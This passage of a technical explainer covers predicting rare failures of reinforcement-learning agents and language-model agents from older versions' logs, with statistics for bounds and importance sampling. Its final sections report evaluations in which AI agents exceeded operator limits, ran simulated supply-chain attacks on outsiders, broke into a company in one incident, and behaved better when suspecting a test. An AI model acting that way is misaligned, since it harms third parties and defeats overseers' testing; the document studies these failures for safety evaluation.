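| Humanoid | 1 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Car | 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

Replay did no better than random testing for the parking agent or the humanoid, but a predictor trained on the same logs found three times as many failures. The numbers are small, and the pass/fail predictor's advantage over replay for the parking agent could be due to chance.

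Near misses may have helped with the humanoid and the car because they don't run out as the agent improves. Late in training, an agent might fail only a few times in 1,000 episodes, but every episode still shows how close it came to failing. A near-miss predictor can therefore learn more from recent versions of the agent, whose weaknesses the current agent is more likely to share.

Many recorded failures aren't enough, either. The 318 failures in the humanoid's log came from roughly 800 episodes, and Biagiola and Tonella report that the agent's performance dropped after the early phase of training. Many of the failures probably came from this drop and had little to do with the finished agent's weaknesses.

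### Do different agents share failures?

Runs of one agent can help test another only if the two share some weaknesses. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that navigate 3D mazes and perform about as well as people on average. They altered the mazes and found some that the agents could not solve, including surprisingly simple ones. These failures carried over to other agents, even ones with very different network designs.

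This supports the idea that some conditions are dangerous for many agents, which g(x) represents in the simplified formula. It doesn't show that a weak agent's failures predict a stronger agent's, because two agents of similar skill can share a weakness that further training would remove. Biagiola and Tonella also note that the search produced mazes that could not have occurred in training, so the shared failures may come from a lack of practice on such mazes.

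*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) provides a smaller piece of evidence from a network that finds shortest paths through mazes. The network isn't a reinforcement-learning agent, but its errors are also rare. Six runs on 1,000 mazes each, three in each of two settings, produced 33 wrong answers on only 20 different mazes. If the errors had fallen on mazes at random, there would have been almost no repeats. One setting was more accurate, with 6 wrong answers in total compared with 27 for the other. Four of the six runs got the same maze wrong, and since each setting had only three runs, at least one of those four used the more accurate setting. At least one difficult maze therefore remained difficult when overall accuracy improved, though one maze is weak evidence.

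### Checking the predictor

A tester can check whether the predictor still applies to the finished agent, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Train a predictor on older checkpoints and use it to predict the failures of the newest ones that still fail often enough to provide about 20 failures. This uses only the log. Compare the result with the score from an ordinary random split, which mixes old and new episodes and so hides any change. Check the top of the ranking separately, because AUROC would not reveal the problem in the A and B example.
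2. Run several checkpoints on the same groups of conditions and compare their failure rates. The weak agent in the example fails ten times as often from type A as from type B. If a later checkpoint failed in 2% of type A runs and 1.5% of type B runs, the order might soon reverse. About 1,000 runs per group would be enough to see that the gap had narrowed this much.
3. Re-run a sample of recorded failures and passes about ten times each, without exploration noise. Use both the finished agent and, if it is available, the checkpoint that produced the original outcome.
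4. During the search, keep track of how many chosen runs fail. About 3% of the chosen runs of the 2018 humanoid ended in a fall. At that rate, there is only a 5% chance that 100 runs in a row all pass. If this happens, check whether the chosen conditions are all alike, and try a smaller pool.
5. Add the results of the search to the training data and refit the predictor.
6. Use some of the runs for random testing throughout.

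The repeated runs help to explain why a recorded failure no longer occurs. The counts below are invented.

| Failures by the original checkpoint | Failures by the finished agent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | The agent learned to handle the condition |
| 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Exploration noise or bad luck caused the recorded failure |
| 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | The agent did not change, and the outcome depends partly on chance |

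Recorded passes are worth including because they can reveal new weaknesses. If the original checkpoint passes all ten runs and the finished agent fails six, training made the agent worse in that condition.

Ten runs are too few to measure small risks. If the finished agent falls in 3% of runs from a given pose, there is a 74% chance that ten runs will show no falls. For a very reliable agent, the tester can therefore confirm that an old failure has become much less likely, but not that it has disappeared.

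### Refitting during the search

The tester learns something about the finished agent from each chosen run, even one that passes. In the A and B example, suppose the tester has run 100 type A conditions and the strong agent has passed them all. If the tester cautiously adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to the count, type A's estimated failure probability is 1/102, or about 1%. This is below the predictor's 2% estimate for type B, so type B moves to the top of the ranking. The search would then need about 158 more runs to find a failure, rather than millions.

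New runs from the stronger agent will barely change the predictor if they count the same as the old ones. A log of 200,000 episodes from the weak agent would contain about 2,000 type A episodes, 400 of them failures. Adding 100 passes by the stronger agent would lower type A's estimated failure rate only from 20% to 19%, and the search would continue as before. The tester can give the new runs more weight, or include a description of the agent so that the predictor can learn that type A is no longer dangerous. The predictor must also be able to recognise what the type A conditions have in common.

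Amirloo Abolfathi, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *CoachNet*, refitted a failure predictor while the agent was still training. Their aim was to give the agent more practice where it was weak. CoachNet, their predictor, receives the agent's age and the first five states of an episode, and estimates whether the agent will go on to fail. If failure seems unlikely, the system usually abandons the episode and starts another. The chance of continuing is

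chance of continuing = min(fᵅ + μ, 1)

Here f is the predicted chance of failure, and α adjusts for predictions that are generally too high or too low. The constant μ is a minimum chance of continuing, which protects against mistakes by the predictor. With μ = 0.1, for example, the agent still completes one in ten of the episodes where f = 0. The researchers propose raising μ gradually to 1, so that training ends with ordinary random episodes.

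CoachNet learns from all the data collected so far but samples recent episodes more often. Amirloo Abolfathi and colleagues tested it on three simulated walking and running tasks, where agents trained with it failed about half as often as agents trained on random episodes. Refitting the predictor every 400,000 steps had only a minor effect, but the researchers expect it to matter more in harder tasks or where the agent's behaviour changes more during training. Their agents were already partly trained before CoachNet was introduced and trained for only a million steps with it, so the original predictor may not have had time to go out of date.

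Like Uesato and colleagues, they warn that the approach could fail if different versions of an agent have unrelated weaknesses. Refitting the predictor cannot fully solve this problem, because it can learn about a new kind of failure only after someone has found an example.

### Reserving some runs for random testing

Random runs can find failures that the predictor has no reason to suspect. They also limit how much a bad predictor can slow the search. If a fixed share of runs is random, the average number of runs to the first failure is at most

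1 / (random share × p)

Making half the runs random gives the factor-of-two limit described earlier. In the A and B example, this would reduce the cost of a failure from 3.6 million runs to about 195,000. A smaller random share costs less when the predictor is good but allows larger losses when it is bad:

| Random share | Worst case, compared with random testing alone | Runs per fall for the median 2018 humanoid |
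|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 33 |
| 10% | 10 times as many runs | 37 |
| 20% | 5 times as many runs | 41 |
| 50% | Twice as many runs | 66 |

Reserving half the runs is a good default when the predictor is untested. If the earlier checks went well, 10% or 20% may be enough.

The limit on losses is less useful when failures are extremely rare. For the 2018 humanoid, the limit is 220,000 runs, twice as many as random testing needs, and few testers could do that many. If a tester had 1,000 runs and made half of them random, the random half would have less than a 0.5% chance of finding a fall. But those 500 runs would protect well against more common failures that the predictor had missed. For example, they would have about a 92% chance of revealing a new weakness that made the finished agent fail once in 200 runs.

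## What can be concluded when the search ends

When the search ends, only the runs a tester reserved for random testing can show that an agent rarely fails. Runs chosen with a predictor can prove that failures exist, and with a suitable correction the tester can also use them to estimate the failure rate.

### When the search finds nothing

If the agent passes 10,000 runs chosen by the predictor, that is evidence only about the conditions the predictor scores highly. For example, a search that runs the highest-scoring of 1,000 randomly drawn conditions will almost never run one that outscores only 90% of all conditions, because the other 999 draws would all have to score even lower. If all the agent's failures start from conditions that score no higher than this, the search will almost certainly find none, however often the agent fails in use.

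Random runs give a bound that does not depend on the predictor. If a share s of N runs is random, the 3/n rule for random testing applies to those s × N runs. A tester who sees no failures can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate satisfies

p ≤ 3 / (s × N)

With 10,000 runs, half of them random, the bound is 3/5,000, or about 1 in 1,700.

| Random share of 10,000 runs | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures (95% confidence) |
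|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 20% | 1 in 670 |
| 10% | 1 in 330 |
| None | No bound |

The chosen runs do not lower the bound. A tester who made half the runs random would need 660,000 runs to lower it to 1 in 110,000, the failure rate of the median 2018 humanoid.

The tester can count the chosen runs for more only by assuming that the predictor works equally well on a new agent, and a search that finds no failures can't check this. Under that assumption, if the predictor made failures 3,100 times as common, as it did for that humanoid, 5,000 chosen runs without a failure would put p below about 1 in 5 million. This claim is still worth reporting if the tester states the assumption and gives the other bound beside it.

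*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often language models get school maths problems wrong, using problems generated from templates. When a model made no errors in a million problems, the paper reports only that its error rate is below 0.00053%, with 99% confidence. The method starts with random problems and changes the selection only after finding an error, so in these cases all the problems were random.

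When best-of-n selection finds failures, they give a lower bound on the failure rate p. Selection can make failures at most n times as common, however good the predictor is, so p is at least the share of chosen runs that fail, divided by n. The median 2018 humanoid fell in 1 of 33 chosen runs with n = 10,000, which implies a failure rate of at least 1 in 330,000.

### Turning failures into a failure rate

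For a closer estimate, the tester can count each failure according to how much more often than normal its condition was chosen. Statisticians call this importance sampling. With d(x) and q(x) again as the normal and chosen densities of conditions,

weight w(x) = d(x) / q(x)

estimate of p = (sum of the weights of the failed runs) / N

In the earlier example, one pose in 10,000 is awkward, and the humanoid falls from awkward poses one time in eleven. If the tester starts half of 1,000 runs from awkward poses, each of those runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 45 of the 500 will end in a fall, so the estimate is 45 × 0.0002/1,000, or about 1 in 110,000, which matches the true rate. A thousand random runs would almost certainly have produced no falls.

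The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, because q(x) cancels:

average contribution of one run = ∫ q(x) × w(x) × f∗(x) dx = ∫ d(x) × f∗(x) dx = p

This works with any predictor, as long as every condition that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected. The tester must also know q(x), which rules out hill climbing and genetic algorithms. Best-of-n selection also works poorly, because it gives most conditions almost no chance of being selected.

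Uesato and colleagues therefore use a gentler method to estimate failure rates:

1. Draw a condition from the normal distribution.
2. Accept it with probability f(x)ᵅ, where f(x) is the predicted chance of failure and α is a setting. Otherwise draw again.
3. Run the agent from the accepted condition. If it fails, add 1/f(x)ᵅ to a running total.
4. At the end, divide the total by the number of runs and multiply by the average of f(x)ᵅ over a large random sample of conditions. This average requires only the predictor.

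Halving every prediction would leave the estimate unchanged on average, so the predictor only has to get the relative risks right.

### Failures the predictor underrates

An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in any one search. Suppose the predictor scores some dangerous conditions so low that the tester picks them 100 times less often than normal. A failure under one of these conditions would have a weight of 100, so in a search of 1,000 runs it would raise the estimated failure rate by ten percentage points. Most searches would contain no such failure, and their estimates would be too low.

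The results may give no sign that the search has missed a region of failures. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove this for a system with a single input that follows a standard normal distribution and causes failure at either extreme. For example, suppose the system fails above 4 or below −3, and the tester draws inputs from a normal distribution centred on 4. The estimated failure rate will settle near 1 in 32,000, although the true rate is about 1 in 720. Most failures lie below −3, where the tester would draw an input about once in 800 billion tries. The failures the tester finds have reasonable weights, so the calculated margin of error looks fine.

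Mixing in random runs limits how much a single failure can count. If a share s of the runs is random, the tester picks every condition at least s times as often as normal, so no weight can exceed 1/s. With 10% random runs in the example, a failure below −3 would turn up about once in 7,400 runs and count as at most ten failures. Kim and colleagues draw between 10% and 50% of their problems at random for this reason.

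### Why the best selection uses a square root

When chance affects the outcome, the most precise estimate comes from choosing conditions in proportion to the square root of their failure probability. To see why, consider the variance of one run's contribution, which is its average square minus p². The outcome is 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing, and

average square = ∫ q(x) × w(x)² × f∗(x) dx = ∫ d(x)² × f∗(x) / q(x) dx

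The tester wants the q(x) that makes this as small as possible while still adding up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one condition to another must make no difference, so d(x)² × f∗(x) / q(x)² must be the same everywhere. Therefore

q(x) is proportional to d(x) × √f∗(x)

A condition that is 100 times as dangerous as another equally common one should get ten times as many runs. Choosing conditions in proportion to f∗(x) would give it 100 times as many, which is too many. Suppose, for example, that 1% of conditions lead to failure one time in ten and the other 99% one time in 10,000. The table shows how many runs it takes to estimate p with a standard error of 10%.

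| How the tester chooses conditions | Share of runs from dangerous conditions | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 91,000 |
| In proportion to √f∗ | 24% | 14,000 |
| In proportion to f∗ | 91% | 91,000 |

Choosing in proportion to f∗ is no better than random testing here. The tester sees many failures from dangerous conditions, but a failure from an ordinary condition appears only about once in 111,000 runs and then counts as 11 failures. If the outcome did not depend on chance, f∗ would always be 0 or 1 and the two rules would be the same.

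*Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Cao and Choe, 2018) gives formulas for a tester who can run each chosen condition several times. Under these formulas, the tester chooses conditions almost in proportion to f∗ but repeats the less dangerous ones more often. Multiplying the two formulas shows that the total number of runs for a condition is proportional to √(f∗ × (1 − f∗)), which is almost the same square-root rule when failures are rare.

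The tester has only f, an estimate of f∗, so Uesato and colleagues let α vary. An α of 1/2 gives the square-root rule, and an α of 0 gives random testing. They suggest a larger α if the predictor overestimates the risk and a smaller α if it underestimates the risk. Because only relative risks count, this advice matters only when the predictor's errors differ between conditions. A smaller α is safer for a tester who worries about missed failures, because it spreads the runs more evenly.

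### How well the estimates worked

Uesato and colleagues counted an estimate as successful if it was within a factor of three of the true failure rate. The table shows how many runs are needed for a 95% chance of success.

| | Random testing | Predictor-guided estimate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | About 14 times |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

At 2.5 seconds per run, the humanoid simulations would take about 15 days on one processor with random testing and about 10 hours with the predictor, plus the time to train the predictor and score poses. The predictor speeds up estimation much less than failure search, because an estimate needs several failures, including some from conditions the predictor does not rank highest.

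Uesato and colleagues argue that these results also show good coverage, meaning that the chosen runs sample from all possible failures. They reason that if the predictor had caused some failures to be vastly undersampled, their large weights would have made the estimates erratic. But Arief and colleagues' example shows that estimates can agree closely with one another while missing a whole group of failures, so stable estimates alone do not establish good coverage.

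The experiment is better evidence than the argument because Uesato and colleagues measured the true failure rates separately, using 5 million random runs for Driving and 20 million for Humanoid. If the predictor had missed most of the risk, the estimates would have clustered below a third of the true rate and failed the test.

However, the test would not have detected a smaller gap. If the chosen runs missed half the risk, the estimates would cluster around half the true rate, which would still count as a success. The results show that the runs covered at least about a third of the risk in each domain, but not that they covered every kind of failure. The humanoid's true rate was also uncertain by up to 20%, so even a much stricter test could not have detected a missing group that caused, say, 10% of the falls.

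Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that an estimate based on few runs will often be too low if the predictor underestimates the risk in some conditions. They give two reasons to think this problem is limited. The first is that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates risk. This is weak reassurance, because overestimating every risk equally doesn't make the underrated conditions any more likely to be tested. The second is that the humanoid's nearest-neighbour model gives high scores to unfamiliar poses, which does help get them tested.

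Few testers could check their own estimates this way, since 20 million humanoid runs would take one processor about 19 months. Testers could instead try the method on an earlier checkpoint that fails more often, which would take fewer runs. If that checkpoint fails once in 500 runs, 50,000 random runs would produce about 100 failures, enough to see whether the predictor-guided estimate is close. The finished agent could still have weaknesses that the checkpoint lacks.

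Kim and colleagues also checked their method against a reference error rate, calculated from a billion simulated draws of stored answers. They repeated each estimate 100 times and compared the resulting 99% confidence intervals with the reference rate. Most settings needed less than half as many model runs as random testing, and the largest reduction was 156-fold. But they report reductions only for settings whose intervals contained the reference rate about 99% of the time, and a tester without a reference could not tell which settings met this condition.

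A margin of error usually leaves out the possibility that the predictor is wrong. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used a predictor to choose 50 trials of a real robot arm placing a banana on a plate. They estimated a failure rate of 3.7% for their improved system, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. They also report an effective sample size, which shows how much precision the uneven weights cost:

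effective sample size = (sum of all weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size was 12.4, so the 50 trials gave about as much precision as 12 equally weighted ones. He and colleagues note that their intervals do not account for uncertainty in the predictor.

### Choosing the most reliable checkpoint

Developers can use the same estimates to choose the version of an agent with the lowest estimated failure rate for deployment. Uesato and colleagues tried this on their 50 humanoid checkpoints, which were spaced evenly through training after its earliest phase. Random testing had left 36 of them tied with no falls. Ties like this are expected because 500,000 runs divided equally give each checkpoint 10,000, and a checkpoint that falls once in 30,000 runs has a 72% chance of completing 10,000 without a fall.

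The predictor-guided estimates quickly exposed the weak checkpoints, and the one they selected was more than three times as robust as the one selected by random testing. An earlier workshop version of the paper gives the median results over five repetitions:

| How the checkpoint was selected | Runs per fall |
|---|---|
| Random testing | 30,000 |
| Taking the last checkpoint | 50,000 |
| Predictor-guided estimates | 100,000 |

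Uesato and colleagues report that choosing a checkpoint by random testing did worse than taking the last one, and that each of the five checkpoints chosen with the predictor was more robust than any of the five chosen by random testing. The size of the improvement is less certain, because their 160,000 runs per checkpoint were too few to measure such low failure rates precisely.

Comparing checkpoints can be easier than measuring one checkpoint's failure rate. If the predictor misses a quarter of every checkpoint's failures, all the estimates are too low but the order is still right. The comparison goes wrong if only some checkpoints have weaknesses that the predictor misses, because the selection then favours those checkpoints. Even with a good predictor, the lowest of 50 estimates is probably low partly by luck. The tester should therefore estimate the selected checkpoint's failure rate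 again with fresh runs, some of them random.

Uesato and colleagues call it crude to divide runs equally among checkpoints. A tester could instead drop checkpoints as soon as they look clearly worse and use the remaining runs on the best few.

### What to report

Finding no failures in 10,000 runs could mean that the failure rate is below 1 in 3,300, or it could set no bound on the rate, depending on how the tester chose the runs. A useful report gives enough detail for a reader to tell which. The table shows an invented example for a humanoid agent.

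| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure definition | Head drops below 0.7 metres within 1,000 steps |
| Conditions covered | Standing poses taken from episodes without a fall |
| Source of the predictor's data | Last 200,000 training episodes, including noisy copies of the agent |
| Test runs | 5,000 random and 5,000 chosen, each the best of 10,000 poses |
| Failures | None in the random runs and 150 in the chosen runs |
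| Novel failures | All 150, in four groups according to how the body fell |
| Checks on the predictor | Ranked failures of the newest usable checkpoints well; 12 of 40 recorded failures still occurred when re-run |
| Failure rate | Below 1 in 1,700 and above 1 in 400,000, each with 95% confidence |

The upper limit on the failure rate comes from the random runs. The lower limit is the 3% failure rate of the chosen runs, reduced to allow for chance and then divided by the pool size of 10,000. The range is wide, but neither limit depends on the predictor being right. A tester who adds a narrower importance-sampling estimate should also publish each run's weight, so readers can see whether a few runs dominate the result.

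The number of runs should include any used to collect data, try out settings or carry out searches that the tester later abandoned. The report should also identify the exact checkpoint, since robustness can rise or fall between checkpoints. If developers retrain the agent on the failures found, the old failure rate no longer applies, and the new version needs its own random runs.

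## Driving software, robots and language-model agents

Driving software is the closest match to the method outside small simulators. Researchers at Waymo used the failures of several driving programs to predict which traffic situations would be hard for a new one, although they didn't measure how many test runs this would save. In the robot work described here, the predictors learn from the robot's own policy, not from a weaker version. Language-model agents raise a further problem, because some harmful acts take skill that weaker models lack.

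### Predicting hard traffic situations

*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) divides recordings from Waymo's cars into ten-second segments. Each segment sets the initial conditions for a simulation of the recorded scene, in which a planner, the software that decides how the car moves, controls the car. Waymo's engineers already run these simulations to look for problems in planners under development, so collecting the failures takes no extra work.

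The researchers trained a network on 5,600 segments in which a planner caused a collision or near miss and 80,000 in which it did not. The network receives no description of the planner, so it learns how dangerous each segment was on average for several planners driving in different areas.

Unlike a parking layout, a traffic scene has no fixed list of settings, so the researchers drew each segment as two overhead images. One shows the recorded car's path, and the other shows the road and everyone else on it. They first trained a network to tell whether two images came from the same segment. This training needed no examples of failures, and it taught the network to summarise a scene as a list of numbers, which the failure predictor takes as input.

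Bronstein and colleagues then applied the predictor, without adjusting it, to a new planner that had learned by imitating recorded driving. The new planner collided, left the road and strayed from its route more often in segments with higher predicted difficulty, although the predictor had learned only about collisions and near misses. The new planner's recordings were made at least six months after the predictor's training data, so the predictor had not memorised them.

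However, the new planner was probably a worse driver than the ones the predictor learned from. It collided in about 1.5% of ordinary segments. For the older planners, the researchers had cut the number of safe segments by "multiple orders of magnitude" to reach 80,000. If that means at least a hundredfold, the original data had 8 million or more safe segments, and the older planners failed in at most 0.07% of segments. The two rates count slightly different events, but the gap is large. The result therefore shows that better planners' failures can be used to predict a worse planner's failures, whereas testers usually need to predict a better planner's failures from those of worse ones.

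Bronstein and colleagues used the scores to choose training data. A planner trained on a tenth of the data, with more and more weight on hard segments, had about 15% fewer collisions than one trained on all of the data. Training on only the easiest tenth nearly tripled the collision rate.

Any measurement of how much testing a predictor saves would need to compare it with a simple rule, such as dropping segments in which Waymo's car is the only road user moving. These made up about half of one sample of segments, so dropping them could as much as double the failure rate of the remaining tests. Bronstein and colleagues mention a similar rule as a possible alternative to their model but did not try it.

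### Skipping tests that a car will probably pass

Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, built SDC-Scissor, a tool that skips simulator tests it predicts a car will pass. One test can take several minutes. The initial condition is the shape of a single flat road, and the car fails if it leaves its lane. Neither of the two driving programs they tested had an earlier version to serve as a weaker agent, so the predictor learned from runs of the program under test.

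Birchler and colleagues' logistic-regression model flagged 80% of the roads on which the car failed, and the car failed on 65% of the flagged roads. The model's overall accuracy was 70%. These figures imply that the car failed on about 48% of all the roads, so a flagged road was only about 1.4 times as likely to cause a failure as a random one. The researchers report that their tool avoided half of the unnecessary tests.

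When failures are rare, this kind of filter would save far fewer runs than best-of-n selection. The same figures imply that it flags about 39% of the safe roads. With those error rates, a tester whose program fails once in 100,000 runs would still need about 49,000 runs per failure. The filter also discards one failure in five, which is a serious drawback for a developer checking for every known fault.

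A predictor trained on one driving program did worse on the other. One program calculates a maximum safe speed for each bend from its radius, while the other has a "risk factor" setting that makes it cut corners at higher values, so a road on which one fails may be easy for the other. Waymo's predictor may have transferred better because it learned from several planners, which is a reason to train on every earlier version available.

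A tester could also check the method with little effort by treating the program at a reckless risk setting as the weaker agent and seeing whether its failures predict those at a careful setting. Birchler and colleagues plan to compare successive versions of the programs if developers release them.

### Predicting how a robot will handle changed surroundings

A robot trained only on human demonstrations has no training log of its own failures. To build a failure predictor from weaker versions of the robot's policy, a tester would have to run saved checkpoints on the physical robot, which brings back the data-collection term in the earlier formula.

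Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, avoid this by using the finished policy and edited photographs. They want to know how the robot's success rate will change if, say, the lighting changes or a person stands nearby. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect camera images from the start of ordinary episodes.
2. Use an image-editing model to make the change, such as adding a bin to the table. A second model discards edits that do not match the instruction.
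3. Feed each edited image to the robot's policy and measure how far the policy's internal representation is from its representations of ordinary images.
4. Flag the image if this distance is above a threshold. Set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images it flags equals the robot's ordinary failure rate.
5. Predict that the success rate will be one minus the share of edited images flagged.

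Suppose the robot succeeds in 65% of ordinary trials. The threshold then flags 35% of ordinary images. If it flags 80% of images taken in dimmer light, the predicted success rate in that light is 20%.

Majumdar and colleagues checked their predictions in more than 500 trials on real robots, covering 12 changes and two policies. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height by a few centimetres would lower the success rate more than having a person stand close by. In the real trials, the height change cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

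The predictions require no trials in the changed surroundings, and developers can use them to decide where to collect more training data. Extra data from the three conditions with the worst predictions raised success rates there by a factor of two to seven.

These errors are far too large for an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs. For such an agent, the method should flag only one image in 100,000, so even setting its threshold would take more than 100,000 ordinary images. The method also assumes that the robot fails because a scene is unfamiliar, so it would miss failures in scenes that look normal.

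*RoboMD* (2024) also searches for failures in the finished policy. It uses reinforcement learning to train a second agent to change the robot's surroundings until the policy fails. The paper argues against predictors trained on labelled failures because rare failures are hard to collect, though weaker versions of the robot could supply some of them. The search has a similar problem, because the second agent has almost nothing to learn from if the policy almost never fails.

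### Using old incidents to test a new language model

For a language-model agent, the initial condition is mostly text. It includes the instructions, descriptions of the available tools and often a summary of work already done. The outcome might be whether the agent stays within the limits its operator set.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found such failures by accident in July 2026. Agents had acted outside the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

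AISI then used this and similar incidents to design a test for a newer model. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. In each scenario, an agent faces a difficult security task, earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to be on by mistake. Other language models simulated everything outside the agent, so no real system was at risk. The researchers switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such behaviour.

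In tests for one type of attack on outsiders uninvolved in the task, the pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out the attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 never carried it out in a smaller set of scenarios.

Souly and colleagues used old failures to decide where to look for new ones, as failure prediction does. But they did not train a predictor to score the scenarios, and they did not compare the scenarios with randomly chosen tasks, so their results do not show that this approach reduces the number of test runs needed. At a failure rate of 29%, a tester would see a failure about every three or four runs even without a predictor.

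A second set of scenarios is a closer match. The researchers designed these by hand, selected those in which GPT-5.6 Sol often acted out of scope, and then ran GPT-6 Astra on them. Astra also exceeded its limits in various ways, so scenarios in which an older model often failed were useful for testing a newer one. It is unclear how much more useful they were than unselected scenarios.

OpenAI does something similar when it tests new models on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing. This replays old prompts, so a model can pass every one and still fail on a close variant.

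### Restarting from another model's transcript

Researchers can also use an old transcript to start a test partway through a task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) cut the transcript of the most serious run in the AISI incident just before Mythos 5 took a harmful step. They summarised the work so far, edited the summary in various ways and had seven models continue from it in a simulation. Six of them, including models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often went ahead with the attack, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did not.

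This is evidence that the same starting point can be dangerous for models from different developers. Starting a test there also saves computation, because the tester does not have to simulate the hours of work that led up to the harmful step.

One drawback is that the summary includes a plan that Mythos 5 had already made. Another model might follow that plan even if it was unlikely to come up with it. A failure from this starting point shows how the model behaves once it gets there, but the tester still needs to know how often the model would get there on its own.

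### When failing takes skill

A humanoid needs no skill to fall over, so a weaker one usually falls more often. Some harmful acts by language-model agents are different because the agent has to be capable enough to carry them out. For these acts, it helps to split the failure probability into two parts:

chance of failure = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

As a model improves, better training may make attempts less common while greater skill makes them more likely to succeed.

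| | Older model attempts | Attempts that succeed | Older model fails | Newer model attempts | Attempts that succeed | Newer model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy breach | 5% | 100% | 5% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Difficult breach | 20% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 5% |

A predictor trained on the older model's failures would rank the easy breach first and the difficult one last, even though the newer model fails 50 times as often in the difficult scenario. More runs of the older model would not help, because every run of the difficult scenario would count as a pass. A predictor trained on attempts would rank the two scenarios correctly.

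Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of this when they repeated AISI's test with eight models. They also examined the models' written reasoning in runs that stopped short of an attack, to find the main reason given for stopping.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider | Main reason given for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task's limits, or harmful |
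| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task's limits, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task's limits, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task's limits, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task's limits, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but their stated reasons differed. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, and it often continued the attack when the researchers restarted it from the Mythos 5 transcript, where much of the preparation was already done. Its 0% score in the main test is therefore poor evidence that it would not attack if the attack were easier. A predictor trained only on its main-test outcomes would have no examples of failure.

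Ability can change abruptly between models. In a later AISI test, agents had to gain control of part of a well-defended simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The agents were following instructions, so the test measured skill rather than misbehaviour. But if a harmful act required the same skill, GPT-5.6 Sol's runs would contain no completed examples of it.

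Testers can partly get around this by recording how far each run went. AISI divides the attack into five stages, from looking into an outside target to attempting to deliver the attack. A predictor could learn from the intermediate stages, much as Biagiola and Tonella's predictors learned from near misses. The first stage would probably not be enough, because all eight models often reached it, including those that never attempted to deliver an attack. Testers could also start the older model after the difficult steps, as in the restarted transcripts, and see whether it continues.

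### When newer models fail less often

More capable models do not always fail more often. OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed the limits set for them when a task is difficult or impossible, using lessons from an incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its limits in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The order was reversed in AISI's test of the same two models.

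The two tests used different tasks and different definitions of failure, so both results could be right. Astra's training may have corrected the kind of behaviour OpenAI tested but not the kind AISI tested. A tester cannot assume that a newer model is safer or more dangerous in general, and should check the trend for each type of failure across several versions.

Anthropic's models are a good test case for failure prediction. Mythos 5 attempted the attack in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. Researchers could train a predictor on Mythos 5's runs and check whether it gives high ranks to the scenarios where Mythos 5.1 still fails. Random testing needs about 330 runs to find each of those failures, so a good predictor could save many runs.

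Newer models are better at recognising tests. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, while the reasoning of the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell from this result whether Anthropic's newer models have become safer or only behave better when they suspect a test. The predictor might likewise learn which scenarios look realistic rather than which are dangerous.

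Suspicion can also raise an agent's failure rate in a test. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fake in 89% of runs. If the model attacked partly because it concluded that nobody could be hurt, its failure rate might be lower in real use than in the test. Souly and colleagues still count these attacks as failures, because the instructions prohibited them whether or not the targets were real.

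### Text, labels and long runs

Testers know the distribution of a humanoid's starting poses, but the tasks people will give a language model have no fixed distribution. AISI's 29.2% is an average over scenarios designed to provoke this behaviour, so it does not estimate how often GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary use. Correcting it by importance sampling would require some measure of how common each scenario is in practice.

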